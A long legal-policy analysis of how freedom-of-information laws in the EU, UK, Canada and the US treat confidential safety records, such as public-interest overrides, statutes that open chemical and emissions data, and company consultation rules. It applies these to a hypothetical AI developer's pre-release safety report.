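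Batchelor submitted documents to the court that dated from after the Commission's refusal, and the judges held that these could not have influenced the decision under review. British tribunals also judge the balance as it stood when the authority refused. Someone asking for part A should therefore include evidence such as the developer's published thresholds and any public statement that the model was safe in the request for internal review, because it may be too late to introduce it in court.

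### Partial release and information already in public

An override can apply to only part of a document. In Britain, officials apply the public-interest balance to information rather than to whole documents, so they can release one part and withhold the rest. The EU court in *Pari Pharma* likewise considered the override only for the passages in dispute. A narrow request is therefore easier to justify, because the official weighs the harm from disclosing one finding against the public's interest in that finding, without having to consider test prompts or customer names.

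Officials can also refuse by arguing that other publications have already satisfied the public interest. For AI records, the most likely such publication is the system card. If the developer states plainly in the card that the model crossed the threshold, this weakens both the case for releasing part A and the developer's case that release would cause harm. If the card is vague, the requester can point to what it leaves out. Before launch there is normally no card, and the developer can only promise that the public will learn the result later.

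### *Breyer* and the AI lie detector

The leading EU case on overrides for AI assessments concerns iBorderCtrl, a border technology. In 2016 the EU's Research Executive Agency agreed to fund a three-year project by a group of companies and researchers to develop it. One part of the system was supposed to detect lies by analysing travellers' facial expressions while they answered questions. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and later a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents.

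The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) lists 15 documents, one of which was already public. The agency released three in part and withheld the other 11 in full to protect the participants' commercial interests. The 11 included the ethics adviser's first report, a paper on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, and a review of the project's legality and ethics. These resemble a developer's risk assessment more closely than any other documents the EU courts have considered under the override.

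The General Court ordered the agency to hand over unredacted copies, which the judges read but did not show to Breyer. The court then annulled the refusal in part. The agency had never dealt with Breyer's request for the papers authorising the project. According to Patrick Breyer's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the agency also had to publish ethical and legal evaluations of technologies such as automated deception detection, but only as far as these did not relate specifically to iBorderCtrl, the lie detector that the EU had paid for. A court that took the same approach to the example report might release a passage explaining why biological misuse is dangerous and withhold the finding that this model could help with it.

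On appeal, Breyer accepted that the remaining information was commercially sensitive and relied on the override. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. The law firm summary in De Bandt's *Breyer Case* sets out how it treated each argument:

- **Public money.** The Court accepted that there could be a genuine public interest in a publicly funded project to develop new technology, but held that this was too general to prevail.
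- **Scientific, media and political interest.** The General Court had found that the project's own rules on publishing results satisfied this interest, and that finding stood. The Court of Justice did reject one supporting reason, which was that EU bodies and member states could ask for the information. They would have to keep it confidential, so their access did nothing for the public.
- **Fundamental rights.** The General Court had dismissed this concern because the participants had a legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this was an error, since such a duty does not show that they complied and cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check.

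Neither error changed the result, because the Court treated the reasons containing them as additional ones that the judgment did not need. De Bandt still sees the ruling as a first step towards recognising overrides. Requesters can use it to answer a regulator who argues, as one probably would about AI safety records, that officials have already seen the report and that the law already obliges the developer to manage the risk.

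Developers can use the case as well. According to ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that was disappointed by the appeal ruling, the General Court relied partly on the fact that the documents came from an early stage of the research. The developer of an unreleased model could make the same argument about the example report, but it would be weaker, because iBorderCtrl was a research project that was not meant to produce a working system with real users, while a developer that tests a model before release usually means to sell it soon.

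### *Public.Resource.Org* and the toy standards

An override succeeded in March 2024, when the Court of Justice decided *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profits, one American and one Irish, had asked the Commission for four technical standards, three on toy safety and one on a test for nickel. A private European standards body had adopted them, and national standards bodies sold copies. The Commission refused access to protect the European body's commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

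The Court of Justice reversed that ruling and annulled the refusal. It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements. People need to be able to read the law to know their rights and check whether a product complies, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The non-profits won because of the documents' legal status, so they did not need to know anything secret about the contents. This avoids the usual difficulty with the requester's burden, but few safety records will have that status. The ruling should help people who want to read the standards that European bodies are writing for the AI Act. It is little help to someone requesting the example report, which records what one company found and has no legal effect on anyone else.

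### Platform risk reports under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Each platform sends its report to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit, but it may remove confidential passages from the published version.

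X, formerly Twitter, sent its first report on September 14, 2023. A journalist requested it from the Commission later that month, and the Commission refused in November to protect X's commercial interests. The journalist asked for a review the next day but did not get an answer until June 2024. By then the Commission had opened an investigation into X, so it refused again, citing a general presumption that the investigation file was confidential. Although the journalist had asked before the investigation began, the Commission applied the facts as they stood when it decided the review. X published a redacted version in November 2024, and the journalist objected to the redactions.

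The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued in May, closed the case with a finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered it unreasonable to presume that a whole report is confidential when the law requires the platform to publish it regardless of any investigation. The Commission should have examined the report itself, including the passages that X had removed.

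The European Commission and the Ombudsman, Anjinho, also disagreed about the override. In its reply to her recommendation, the Commission argued that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance, or to understand the risks of using it, is a private interest, and that private interests do not add up to a public one. It said that its own supervision best protects the public interest in enforcing the Act. Anjinho answered that platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which are problems for society as well as for the individual victims. She added that timely information helps people decide whether a service is safe to use, and that fast-developing AI tools strengthen the public interest in that information.

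Anjinho has the better argument. The Commission's view would turn almost any public safety concern into a private interest, since every danger to the public is also a danger to individuals. But the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes, and the Commission did not change its position.

The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on access to one of these risk reports. In *Batchelor*, the closest judgment, the court did not decide whether a presumption of confidentiality covers files under the Digital Markets Act, because the pending lawsuit was enough to justify refusing access. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the Commission's 2024 rules nevertheless extend such presumptions to proceedings under both digital laws without citing a supporting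 court decision.

A request to the Commission for an AI developer's model report would start from a weaker position than the request for X's report. Anjinho relied heavily on the platforms' legal duty to publish, whereas signatories to the EU's AI code of practice only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

### How often overrides succeed

There are no good figures on how often overrides succeed. Wyatt's study analyses the EU case law but doesn't calculate a success rate. It finds that after *Turco* the courts almost never made an institution accept an override it had rejected. *Public.Resource.Org*, decided after the study, is an important exception. In *Pari Pharma*, the requester succeeded only because the agency had already sided with it.

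Successful overrides inside the institutions are harder to see, because the institutions don't have to give reasons when they release a document. Bart Driessen, a long-serving member of the Council's legal service whom Wyatt cites, has written that institutions do sometimes find an override, but rarely. Wyatt once obtained a document from the Council through an override, after a detailed second application, and doubts that people without a specialist's knowledge would find it as easy.

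Official statistics show how much institutions release, but not why. The European Commission refused 22.8% of requests at the first stage, gave partial access in 48.7% and full access in 28.5%, according to its *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026). When requesters asked for a review, 19.5% of the outcomes were full access and 46.3% were partial revisions in their favour. The protection of investigations made up 8.0% of the exceptions applied at the first stage and 21.5% on review, while the share for commercial interests fell from 13.9% to 8.9%. The investigations exception was therefore more common than the commercial one on review, which is a discouraging sign for requests about AI developers under investigation.

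Requesters who win in court often win on grounds other than a public-interest override. In 2025 the General Court gave six judgments on the Commission's refusals, and five went at least partly against the Commission. The best known concerned text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer, and the main issue was whether the Commission had credibly explained why it did not have them. Complaints to the Ombudsman can also succeed on other grounds. In a dispute over food labelling, the campaign group Foodwatch argued that public health created an override, but the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) found that the Commission had not justified its exception in the first place. Requesters may benefit more when officials read exemptions narrowly than when they apply overrides generously.

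Courts still protect commercial secrecy in some important cases. In a dispute over technical data on BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, the General Court sided with the company's commercial interests, according to the legal publisher Chambers, which calls that outcome rare. An appeal is pending.

Wyatt finds that British tribunals routinely apply the public-interest balance and have given it substance. In the *Derry* case on Ryanair's airport charges, the Information Tribunal accepted that disclosure could hurt the council's position with other airlines, but ordered it anyway because of the public interest in how a publicly funded airport was run. Government statistics count the exemptions that departments apply, so they miss cases where a department decides that the balance favours release. The EU's figures also miss successful overrides.

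### Criticism of the EU override

Wyatt mainly objects that the requester has to argue from the contents of a document that the institution refuses to show. Officials know that a court will seldom examine their assessment, so they have little reason to weigh the interests carefully. He also argues that because the courts rarely rule on the substance, their judgments don't show what an overriding interest would look like.

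Judges can read the documents themselves, as they did in *Breyer*, which protects the requester from an institution that misdescribes a document. This does not solve the problem Wyatt identifies, because the court still assesses the override on the arguments the requester was able to make.

Others doubt that judges should decide what is in the public interest, since that is a political question. Wyatt replies that EU judges often do so elsewhere, for example when they decide whether consumer protection or public health justifies a restriction on trade. If judges don't decide, the institutions' own lawyers usually do, and they are no more accountable to voters.

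The Commission's more practical defence is that companies and regulators need a confidential dialogue, and that the regulator acts for the public. Anjinho pointed out that platforms can't simply stop talking, because the law requires them to supply the information and they face fines if they don't. The Commission's argument is very weak when the requester wants to know what the regulator did after reading the report, because the regulator is then judging whether the public needs to check the regulator's own work.

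Wyatt would prefer to move the burden to the institution but doubts that the courts will change their approach. In 2011 the European Parliament proposed an automatic override for documents relating to fundamental rights, the rule of law, the management of public funds or a healthy environment, but the reform stalled. Public safety was not on the list, so even under that rule a requester would have had to present part A as a matter of fundamental rights. Finland avoids the problem by having no general public-interest test. Officials there apply 32 detailed statutory exceptions as written, which makes decisions easier to predict but leaves no way to release an important document that the legislature did not foresee.

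### The example report under three tests

Suppose the developer gave the same 40-page report, voluntarily and in confidence, to the British, EU and Canadian authorities, and someone requested it shortly before the model's launch. The table gives the estimated chance that an override would lead to the disclosure of each part.

| Part | United Kingdom | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: danger finding | Fair; better if the government institute reached the finding itself | Low; very low if the report is in an investigation file | Fair if the danger is to health or safety, but release is optional |
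| B: methods and prompts | Low | Low | None for trade secrets, low for the rest |
| C: unfixed weakness | Very low until the developer fixes it | None if the public security exception applies | Very low until the developer fixes it |
| D: customers and release date | Low | Low | Almost none |

**Part A.** In Britain, section 41 would force the requester to rely on the public-interest defence to breach of confidence, which fails if the arguments for and against disclosure are equally strong. The requester's best precedent is *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984). Two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish, even though the company had done nothing wrong, because an inaccurate machine could lead to wrongful convictions. A company's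 private evidence that its product is dangerous is similar. The developer would reply that nobody was using the model yet, and that it would announce the finding at launch. If the AI Security Institute had reached the finding itself, section 43 would apply, and the requester would win if the arguments were equally strong.

The EU requester would first challenge the claim of commercial harm, because if that challenge succeeds, no override is needed. If it failed, a general appeal to the importance of AI safety would also fail, as Batchelor's arguments did. A better argument would start from something specific, such as the developer's published promise not to release a model above the threshold without stronger safeguards. The requester could say that disclosure would show whether the promise applied to this model, and could cite *Breyer* to argue that a duty to take precautions does not prove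 that the developer took them.

A finding that the model could help someone make a weapon fits the wording of Canada's section 20(6) better than it fits the EU case law, and the requester doesn't need to show wrongdoing. The official would weigh the finding against the developer's financial and competitive losses and could release it only if those losses were clearly smaller. Even then, release is optional, so a cautious official could refuse. If the government had run the tests itself, a separate Canadian rule on product testing might make the override unnecessary.

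**Part B.** A requester might want the prompts to check whether the tests were any good. British and EU officials could weigh that interest even if the prompts were trade secrets. A Canadian official who classed them as trade secrets could not weigh it, so a developer in Canada gains a lot by calling them trade secrets.

**Part C.** No sensible weighing would favour publishing a working method of attack, but the tests differ in which harms weigh against publication. Canada's includes harm to the security of the developer's own systems. The UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that an authority relying on several exemptions may add together the public interests behind them, so the department could combine commercial harm with national security. Once the developer had fixed the vulnerability, the security argument would weaken in every jurisdiction. The EU requester would probably gain the most, because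 the exception that allows no override might no longer apply.

**Part D.** The public rarely has a strong interest in a customer list. But if one customer was a police force planning to use the model to assess suspects, British and EU officials could consider the public's interest in knowing that. A Canadian official could do so only if that interest related to health, safety or the environment.

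## Kinds of safety data that statutes make public regardless of confidentiality

A legislature can decide in advance that commercial confidentiality does not protect a certain type of safety data. An official who receives a request then decides only whether the record is of that type, without weighing the public interest. Several older laws on chemicals, pollution and product testing open records this way. California's SB 53 uses the same method to close every incident report to requesters, whatever it contains.

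### Health and safety studies of chemicals

Section 14 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals, generally forbids the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to release information that Exemption 4 of FOIA protects. According to the text on govinfo, section 14(b)(2) lifts that ban for any "health and safety study" of a chemical that is already on sale, or that a company must test or notify EPA about. Section 14(b)(5) stops EPA from using Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for the study. The Act's definition covers any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying information. A company therefore can't keep a toxicity study of such a chemical secret because the results would frighten its customers.

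The rule doesn't allow the release of information that would reveal how a company makes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture. Companies and EPA disagreed for years about whether this limit protected a chemical's name. Without the name, a study showing that a chemical causes cancer is of little use to the people who work with it. In 2010 EPA announced a policy against keeping names in these studies secret, and industry lawyers writing in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged it to reconsider. The environmental law group Earthjustice (2012) accused the chemical industry's trade association of ignoring the Act's plain language and substituting a balancing test. In 2016 Congress added formulas and molecular structures to the limit, but only where they would reveal a manufacturing process.

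The law firm Bergeson & Campbell objects that companies spend millions of dollars on these studies and that EPA misreads section 14 when it publishes full reports. The wording partly supports the firm's reading, since section 14(b)(2) lifts a ban on disclosure but does not order publication. However, EPA cannot refuse a FOIA request for these studies on its usual ground that the information is commercially confidential.

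### Pesticide tests and the bar on multinational competitors

A company must submit test data to EPA to register a pesticide, and must register it before selling it. Section 10(d) of the federal pesticide law, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, makes public all information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered or previously registered pesticide, including tests of safety and effectiveness. Unlike TSCA, Section 10(d) explicitly covers methods, but it does not cover tests on products that EPA has never registered.

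The three exclusions are manufacturing and quality control processes, methods for detecting or measuring deliberately added inert ingredients, and the identity or quantity of those ingredients. EPA can release this information if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can sue, but can shorten the notice to as little as ten days when the danger to public health is imminent.

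Section 10(g) bars EPA from knowingly disclosing the data to anyone working for a business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, including American multinationals, unless the company that submitted the data consents. Without this limit, a rival could use the tests to get its own version approved abroad. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they are not seeking it for such a business and will not deliberately or negligently pass it on to one. EPA keeps a list of those who inspect the data and tells the company who they are. ProPublica's *7 USC 136h(g)* lists the bar among the statutes agencies have cited under Exemption 3.

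The bar is hard to reconcile with public access. A scientist can sign the form and check the company's conclusions, but may hesitate to post the full data online, where any competitor could read it. A similar rule for AI would be even harder to apply, because a finding short enough to fit in a headline can't be kept among approved readers.

### Emissions data

The Clean Air Act lets EPA treat information from polluters as confidential if disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but section 114(c) excludes "emission data" from that protection. EPA's regulation defines emission data as the information needed to determine the identity, amount, frequency, concentration or other air-quality characteristics of what a source emits or may lawfully emit, along with a general description of the source.

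A 1991 notice, which EPA (2025) has attached to its demands for information, lists data fields that always count as emission data. They include the plant's name and address, the emission rate, the height and temperature of the release, and the method the company used to estimate its emissions. Companies can therefore predict, before they fill in a form, what will become public. EPA decides case by case whether other data qualify.

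The definition of emission data is narrower for research and unreleased products. Under EPA's *Special rules governing certain information obtained under the Clean Air Act* (2014), information about them counts as emission data only as far as EPA needs it to state publicly whether a source complies with a standard, or to show whether a standard is achievable. The public can learn whether an unreleased product meets the limit without seeing the research behind it.

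A statute that opens records should state how it affects FOIA. In *Environmental Integrity Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), Judge Kavanaugh considered a Clean Water Act clause under which power plants' records "shall be available to the public" unless they would reveal trade secrets. Environmental groups argued that the clause overrode Exemption 4, which protects much more than trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them because a later statute changes FOIA only if it does so expressly. TSCA's section 14(b)(5) avoids this problem by naming the exemption that EPA may not use.

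In Europe, a 2003 directive bars national authorities from withholding information on emissions into the environment on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and a 2006 regulation bars EU institutions from doing so. The regulation deems there to be an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the requester doesn't have to prove one. This rule does not apply to investigation files.

*Press Release No 128/16* (2016), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises two cases on the scope of the rule. In one, Bayer objected when a Dutch authority agreed to release 35 documents to a bee-protection association, including laboratory studies of an insecticide's effects on bees. In the other, Greenpeace and a pesticide campaign group sought part of an assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. The Court held that the rule covers actual and foreseeable emissions, and the information people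 need to check whether the authority assessed those emissions correctly. It does not cover data on "purely hypothetical" emissions, such as results from a dose far above the permitted maximum. A link to emissions is not enough by itself, and the Court sent the glyphosate case back because the lower court had read the rule too broadly.

The General Court then ruled for the Commission in 2018, partly because glyphosate reaches the environment only in finished products that need their own approval. But in 2019 it annulled the EU food safety agency's refusal to release the methods and results sections of unpublished cancer studies of glyphosate. The methods and results of a toxicity study can therefore count as emissions information.

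### Tests by or for the Canadian government

Section 20(2) of Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) bars government institutions from using the exemption for third-party business information to withhold the results of product or environmental testing done by or for the government. The exemption can still cover testing done for a fee as a service to someone outside government. Other exemptions continue to apply, as the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Section 20(2), (5) and (6): Product or environmental testing* (2008) explains, so a result could still be withheld on national security grounds.

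The Act also requires the institution to explain its test methods in writing when it releases the results, so that readers are less likely to misunderstand them. The disclosure rule does not cover the results of preliminary tests done only to develop a test method.

A 2020 Canadian case shows why a requester might want a firm disclosure rule. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency had commissioned tests on 100 sausages and found meats that the labels didn't mention. When a journalist asked for the makers' names and the records of the follow-up investigation, Concord Premium Meats sued. According to WeirFoulds' *How Is the Sausage Made?*, the Federal Court found that Concord's fear of bad publicity was not enough to block disclosure and allowed release of most of the records, with a note explaining that the agency had found no fraud. The parties argued over the ordinary exemptions, which required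 the court to examine the evidence of harm, and the journalist waited three and a half years.

If Canada's AI safety institute tested a commercial model itself, section 20(2) would probably cover the results, including a finding that the model crossed a danger threshold, like the one in part A of the example report. The section would not cover the example report itself, because the developer ran those tests. The exclusion for preliminary tests could also limit disclosure. Evaluators are still working out how to measure many dangerous abilities, so an official could describe much of their work as developing a method.

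### Clinical reports at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency goes further than most of these laws by publishing clinical data without waiting for a request. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it posts the clinical overview, clinical summaries and trial reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The reports come with the trial protocol, a blank patient form and the statistical methods. The agency generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential, according to its *Clinical data publication* page. Companies can propose exceptions, which the agency reviews, and each redaction in the published version is labelled as protecting either personal data or commercial information. Readers must have an account and accept terms of use.

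The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the policy's first year. The agency published more than 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines, and only 134 of those pages contained commercial redactions. Companies had asked for 454 redactions, counting each one once per document, and the agency rejected 76% of them. The most common reason was weak justification, followed by the information already being public. The redactions it accepted included details of laboratory methods, future development plans and manufacturing information.

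Those numbers suggest that companies ask for much more secrecy than they can justify, at least when a regulator checks their reasons. They don't show that publication was harmless, because the agency itself judged the likely harm and its report doesn't cover what competitors later did with the data.

The policy was easier to suspend than a statute would have been. The agency stopped most publication at the end of 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic prolonged the suspension, although the agency still published data on COVID-19 medicines. It resumed in 2023 with medicines containing new active substances. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) set out a second step for 2025 that would add refused and withdrawn applications, exclude generic medicines and process older files only on request. In 2025, after that step, the agency published documents from 92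 procedures, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Chapter 2*.

Publication by category can also release far more than individual requests do. The European Medicines Agency (2026) reports that it published 2,439,274 pages of clinical data in 2025, compared with 207,730 pages released in response to requests. Another 421 requests were waiting for staff to start on them. The drug industry made 45% of the year's requests, so competitors read these files as well as patients and researchers.

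### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* and the taking of property

Companies can argue that a rule making their data public takes their property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on pesticide data that it gave to EPA. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it challenged section 10(d) and the provisions that let EPA rely on one company's data when considering a rival's application.

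The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, because the law of Missouri, where Monsanto was based, treated them that way. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, since the owner's right consists of keeping others out. But whether publication was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, and the answer changed with the law:

- **Before October 22, 1972**, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
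- **From then until September 30, 1978**, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred EPA from disclosing it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1, 1978**, companies knew that EPA could publish the data. A company that submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell its product, could not call the result a taking.

The Court refused to block disclosure even for the middle period. The use was public, so Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation from the government afterwards.

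Congress could therefore make future AI safety reports public with less legal risk than past ones. CAISI's existing agreements very likely promise confidentiality, and a law that made public the reports already in its files could expose the government to claims like Monsanto's over data submitted from 1972 to 1978. A rule that applied only to later submissions would give developers notice, and a company that disliked the terms of a voluntary agreement could decline to submit anything.

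Warning companies that their data may be published may not be enough to justify publication when the law compels them to submit it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The companies knew the rule in advance, but the court did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes in the state justified giving up their secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described Monsanto's benefit as permission to sell dangerous chemicals and declined to treat selling raisins the same way. AI developers don't need a federal license to sell a model, so they would argue that selling one is more like selling raisins. The government would reply that a model capable of helping someone make a weapon is much closer to a pesticide.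 A law limited to test results would avoid most of this dispute, because test results reveal far less than details of how a model is made.

### What the example report shares with a toxicity study

Part A closely resembles a toxicity result. It reports what a product can do to people outside the company, and a reader can use it without knowing how the developer built the model. The equivalent finding about a chemical would be public under any of the American rules once the product was on sale.

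The case for publishing the test methods in part B is mixed. The pesticide law makes methods public and the medicines agency publishes trial protocols, because nobody can judge a result without knowing how it was obtained. But publishing a toxicity protocol does not change how rats react to a poison, whereas a developer could train a later model on published test prompts, deliberately or by accident. The model would then score well on that test without being any safer. Some prompts could also help an attacker. Publishing a description of the method instead of the prompts avoids both problems, though outsiders could not repeat the test exactly.

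Part C, the unfixed weakness, has no good equivalent in a toxicity study, because a developer can repair a weakness but a chemical's toxicity is lasting. A closer model is the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025), which allows temporary redaction of interim results while a trial is running and its participants or researchers do not know who received which treatment. The reason for that redaction ends on a foreseeable date, and secrecy about part C could also have a foreseeable end.

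For customer names like those in part D, TSCA does not even require a company to justify its claim of confidentiality.

AI results also depend more on how the tests are run. Evaluators who give a model better tools or more attempts can find abilities that others missed, and the developer may update the model a few weeks after the test. A score published without the model version and test conditions could make the model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

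### A definition of AI safety data

A definition modelled on TSCA's "any study", with all its underlying information, would cover too much. Developers run automated tests constantly during training, and most of the results say little about danger. A narrower rule could cover tests that a developer relied on when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally, and tests by or for a government. It would make these items public:

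- the name and version of the model, and the date of the test;
- each dangerous ability tested, the developer's threshold and the result;
- the conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on;
- a general account of the method and of any safeguard that failed, with fuller details once the developer has fixed the weakness or a deadline has passed.

A statute requiring disclosure of AI safety data would leave out the model's weights, source code and training methods, prompts or answers that would help someone cause harm, test questions that evaluators need to reuse, and commercial details such as customers and launch plans. The deadline for disclosing safeguard details would need an exception for weaknesses that nobody has managed to fix.

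The rule should state whether it covers tests with the safeguards removed. A developer could argue that these tests resemble the excessive pesticide doses that the EU court treated as hypothetical, because ordinary customers never use the model without safeguards. That comparison is weak if attackers can get past the safeguards or steal the weights. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, so excluding those results would leave out some of the most useful government evidence.

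The rule should also specify when results become public. A sensible compromise, modeled on the Clean Air Act's rule for unmarketed products, would be to disclose before launch only whether a model crossed the threshold, and to publish the remaining results at launch. A model that the developer uses only internally may never launch, so the rule should set a separate date for publishing its remaining results.

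The statute should bar agencies from using Exemption 4 for the listed information, as TSCA does, and leave the security exemptions in place. It should also let the agency decide what to redact after hearing from the company. The medicines agency's experience suggests that much unjustified secrecy would survive if a company's own confidentiality label were final.

Developers' strongest objection would be that a duty to publish bad results discourages testing. Pesticide makers have the same incentive to avoid tests, but EPA will not register a product without the required data. If AI testing stayed voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could avoid publishing it by never running the test. Congress would therefore need to require the tests as well as make the results public. The usual complaint that rivals get an expensive study for free is weaker for AI, because no regulator would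 approve a rival's model based on someone else's test.

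## Consulting the company and others before disclosure

Officials who receive a request for a safety record often can't tell which passages a rival could use, so most FOI laws have them ask the company that supplied it. The company can then argue for secrecy before the public body decides. The public body makes the final decision in the United States, Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The rules differ on whom officials must ask, how long those people have to reply, and what happens if they don't reply.

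### How a US agency consults a company

In 1987 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12600, which required agencies to notify companies of FOIA requests for their confidential commercial information. According to the Justice Department, a business is entitled to this notice and a chance to object before the agency decides whether to disclose the information. The order leaves the details to each agency's regulations (Reagan Library, 1987).

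Two sets of regulations matter most for AI safety records. The Commerce Department's rule, in the eCFR, covers CAISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director holds records on the government's pre-release review of AI models. It proposed its first FOIA rules in the Federal Register (2026) on March 31 and took comments until May 15.

The process starts before anyone makes a request, when a developer gives CAISI the example report. The developer should mark the passages it considers confidential, either when it submits the report or within a reasonable time afterwards. The marking expires after ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period. If a developer forgets to mark its report, Commerce still notifies it if officials have reason to believe that Exemption 4 may apply. Under the Cyber Director's stricter proposal, a company that had the chance to mark its information and didn't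 would lose the right to notice, unless the office had substantial reason to expect competitive harm.

These rules encourage companies to mark too much, because marking has no downside for them and protects their right to be consulted. Officials can disregard a marking only if it appears "obviously frivolous", and even then Commerce must warn the company seven working days before releasing anything.

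When a request arrives, Commerce must promptly notify the developer by certified mail or similar means if the developer marked the information in good faith or officials suspect that Exemption 4 covers it. The notice describes the information or encloses a copy. Commerce can skip this step if it has already decided to withhold the information, if the information is lawfully public, or if another statute requires its release. Commerce must also tell the requester when it consults the developer. A requester who asks for a marked report and is not told of a consultation can therefore guess that Commerce plans to withhold it.

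The 1987 order defines confidential information by the "substantial competitive harm" that its release could cause, which is close to the test the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*. Both agencies ask instead whether Exemption 4 may protect the information, so a developer can get notice without showing that it would lose business.

Under Commerce's rule, the developer has seven working days, or ten with an extension, to justify keeping each passage secret. The rule doesn't require the developer to explain how release would hurt the company, but a careful developer would do so anyway, because the agency normally has to show foreseeable harm if the requester sues. The Cyber Director's office would require a detailed statement covering every FOIA exemption the company relies on. It would set the deadline case by case, promising only a "reasonable time", and would ignore anything that arrived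 late.

If Commerce decides to release information over an objection, its second notice must give its reasons, describe what it will release and set a release date seven working days after the developer receives the notice, or ten if Commerce granted an extension. If the requester sues, Commerce must tell the developer promptly. The Cyber Director's proposal would also make the developer give the government's lawyers whatever help they required.

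Consulting a company doesn't stop FOIA's 20-working-day clock, and the ten-day extension for consulting another agency doesn't apply. The Cyber Director's office would put requests that need a company's review in its slowest queue. A requester can go to court once the deadline passes, but an agency still waiting for a company's answer has a fairly sympathetic explanation for the delay.

Executive Order 12600 also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that never received notice would have to rely on the agency's own regulation, which is harder to enforce if it specifies a "reasonable time" than if it specifies seven days.

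### Tesla's request to NHTSA

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) is a real example of a confidentiality claim. Tesla sent the letter on December 16 with its answer to a request from NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, for data on 22 incidents. Tesla claimed confidentiality for everything it had marked "Confidential Business Information" in a page header or tab, or "CBI" in a file name.

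The letter's first argument is that Tesla customarily keeps this kind of information private and shares it only with advisers and other government agencies that must protect it. That argument addresses the *Argus Leader* test well. The argument about harm is much weaker. Tesla wrote that release would reveal details of its software, how its vehicles operate and transmit data, and how it investigates incidents, but did not explain how a competitor would use any of this. In the beef case, Judge Mehta accepted a claim of harm from an executive who did explain how a competitor would use the information.

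An AI developer could attach a nearly identical letter to the example report. That would probably be enough for Commerce to notify the developer of a request, but the letter would be a poor objection to disclosure because Commerce wants reasons for each passage. The developer would also need to take care with the claim about internal investigations. Its method for finding dangerous behaviour might deserve protection, but the requester wants to know what behaviour it found.

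### Consultation in other countries

Sections 27 and 28 of Canada's Access to Information Act set a fixed timetable for consulting companies. If an institution intends to release a record that it thinks might contain a company's trade secrets or confidential information, or might harm a company if released, it must make every reasonable effort to notify that company within 30 days of the request. The company has 20 days to object, normally in writing, and the institution must decide within 30 days of the notice whether to release the record. The company cannot veto a release, but it has 20 days after the decision to ask the Federal Court for a review before the requester receives anything.

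In the EU, Article 4(4) of Regulation 1049/2001 requires an institution to consult the third party unless it is already clear whether the document should be disclosed. The European Commission's (2024) rules for its own documents define the third party as the document's author, who gets at least five working days to reply. The Commission can release a document over the author's objection, but it must first explain how to challenge the decision in court and wait ten working days after the author acknowledges the notice.

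National governments come much closer to a veto. When a member state objects to the release of its own document and cites one of the regulation's exceptions, the Commission only has to check that the reasons are valid on their face. If a national authority tested a model and sent the results to the Commission, its objection would probably be enough to block their release. The environmental law group ClientEarth challenged the 2024 rules in court in September 2025, but its complaint concerned access to files on ongoing cases, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

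Britain relies on guidance in the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information Code of Practice* (2018), which recommends consulting anyone whose interests a release is likely to affect and notes that a contract may require consultation. Authorities should give a company's views appropriate weight but don't have to accept them. The code treats advance warning of a release as best practice but sets no minimum period. When an authority is weighing the public interest, the code allows extra time for consultation, usually no more than 20 working days.

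If a company does not respond to a British authority's consultation, a tribunal may discount the authority's own guesses about harm to the company, as in the *Derry* case.

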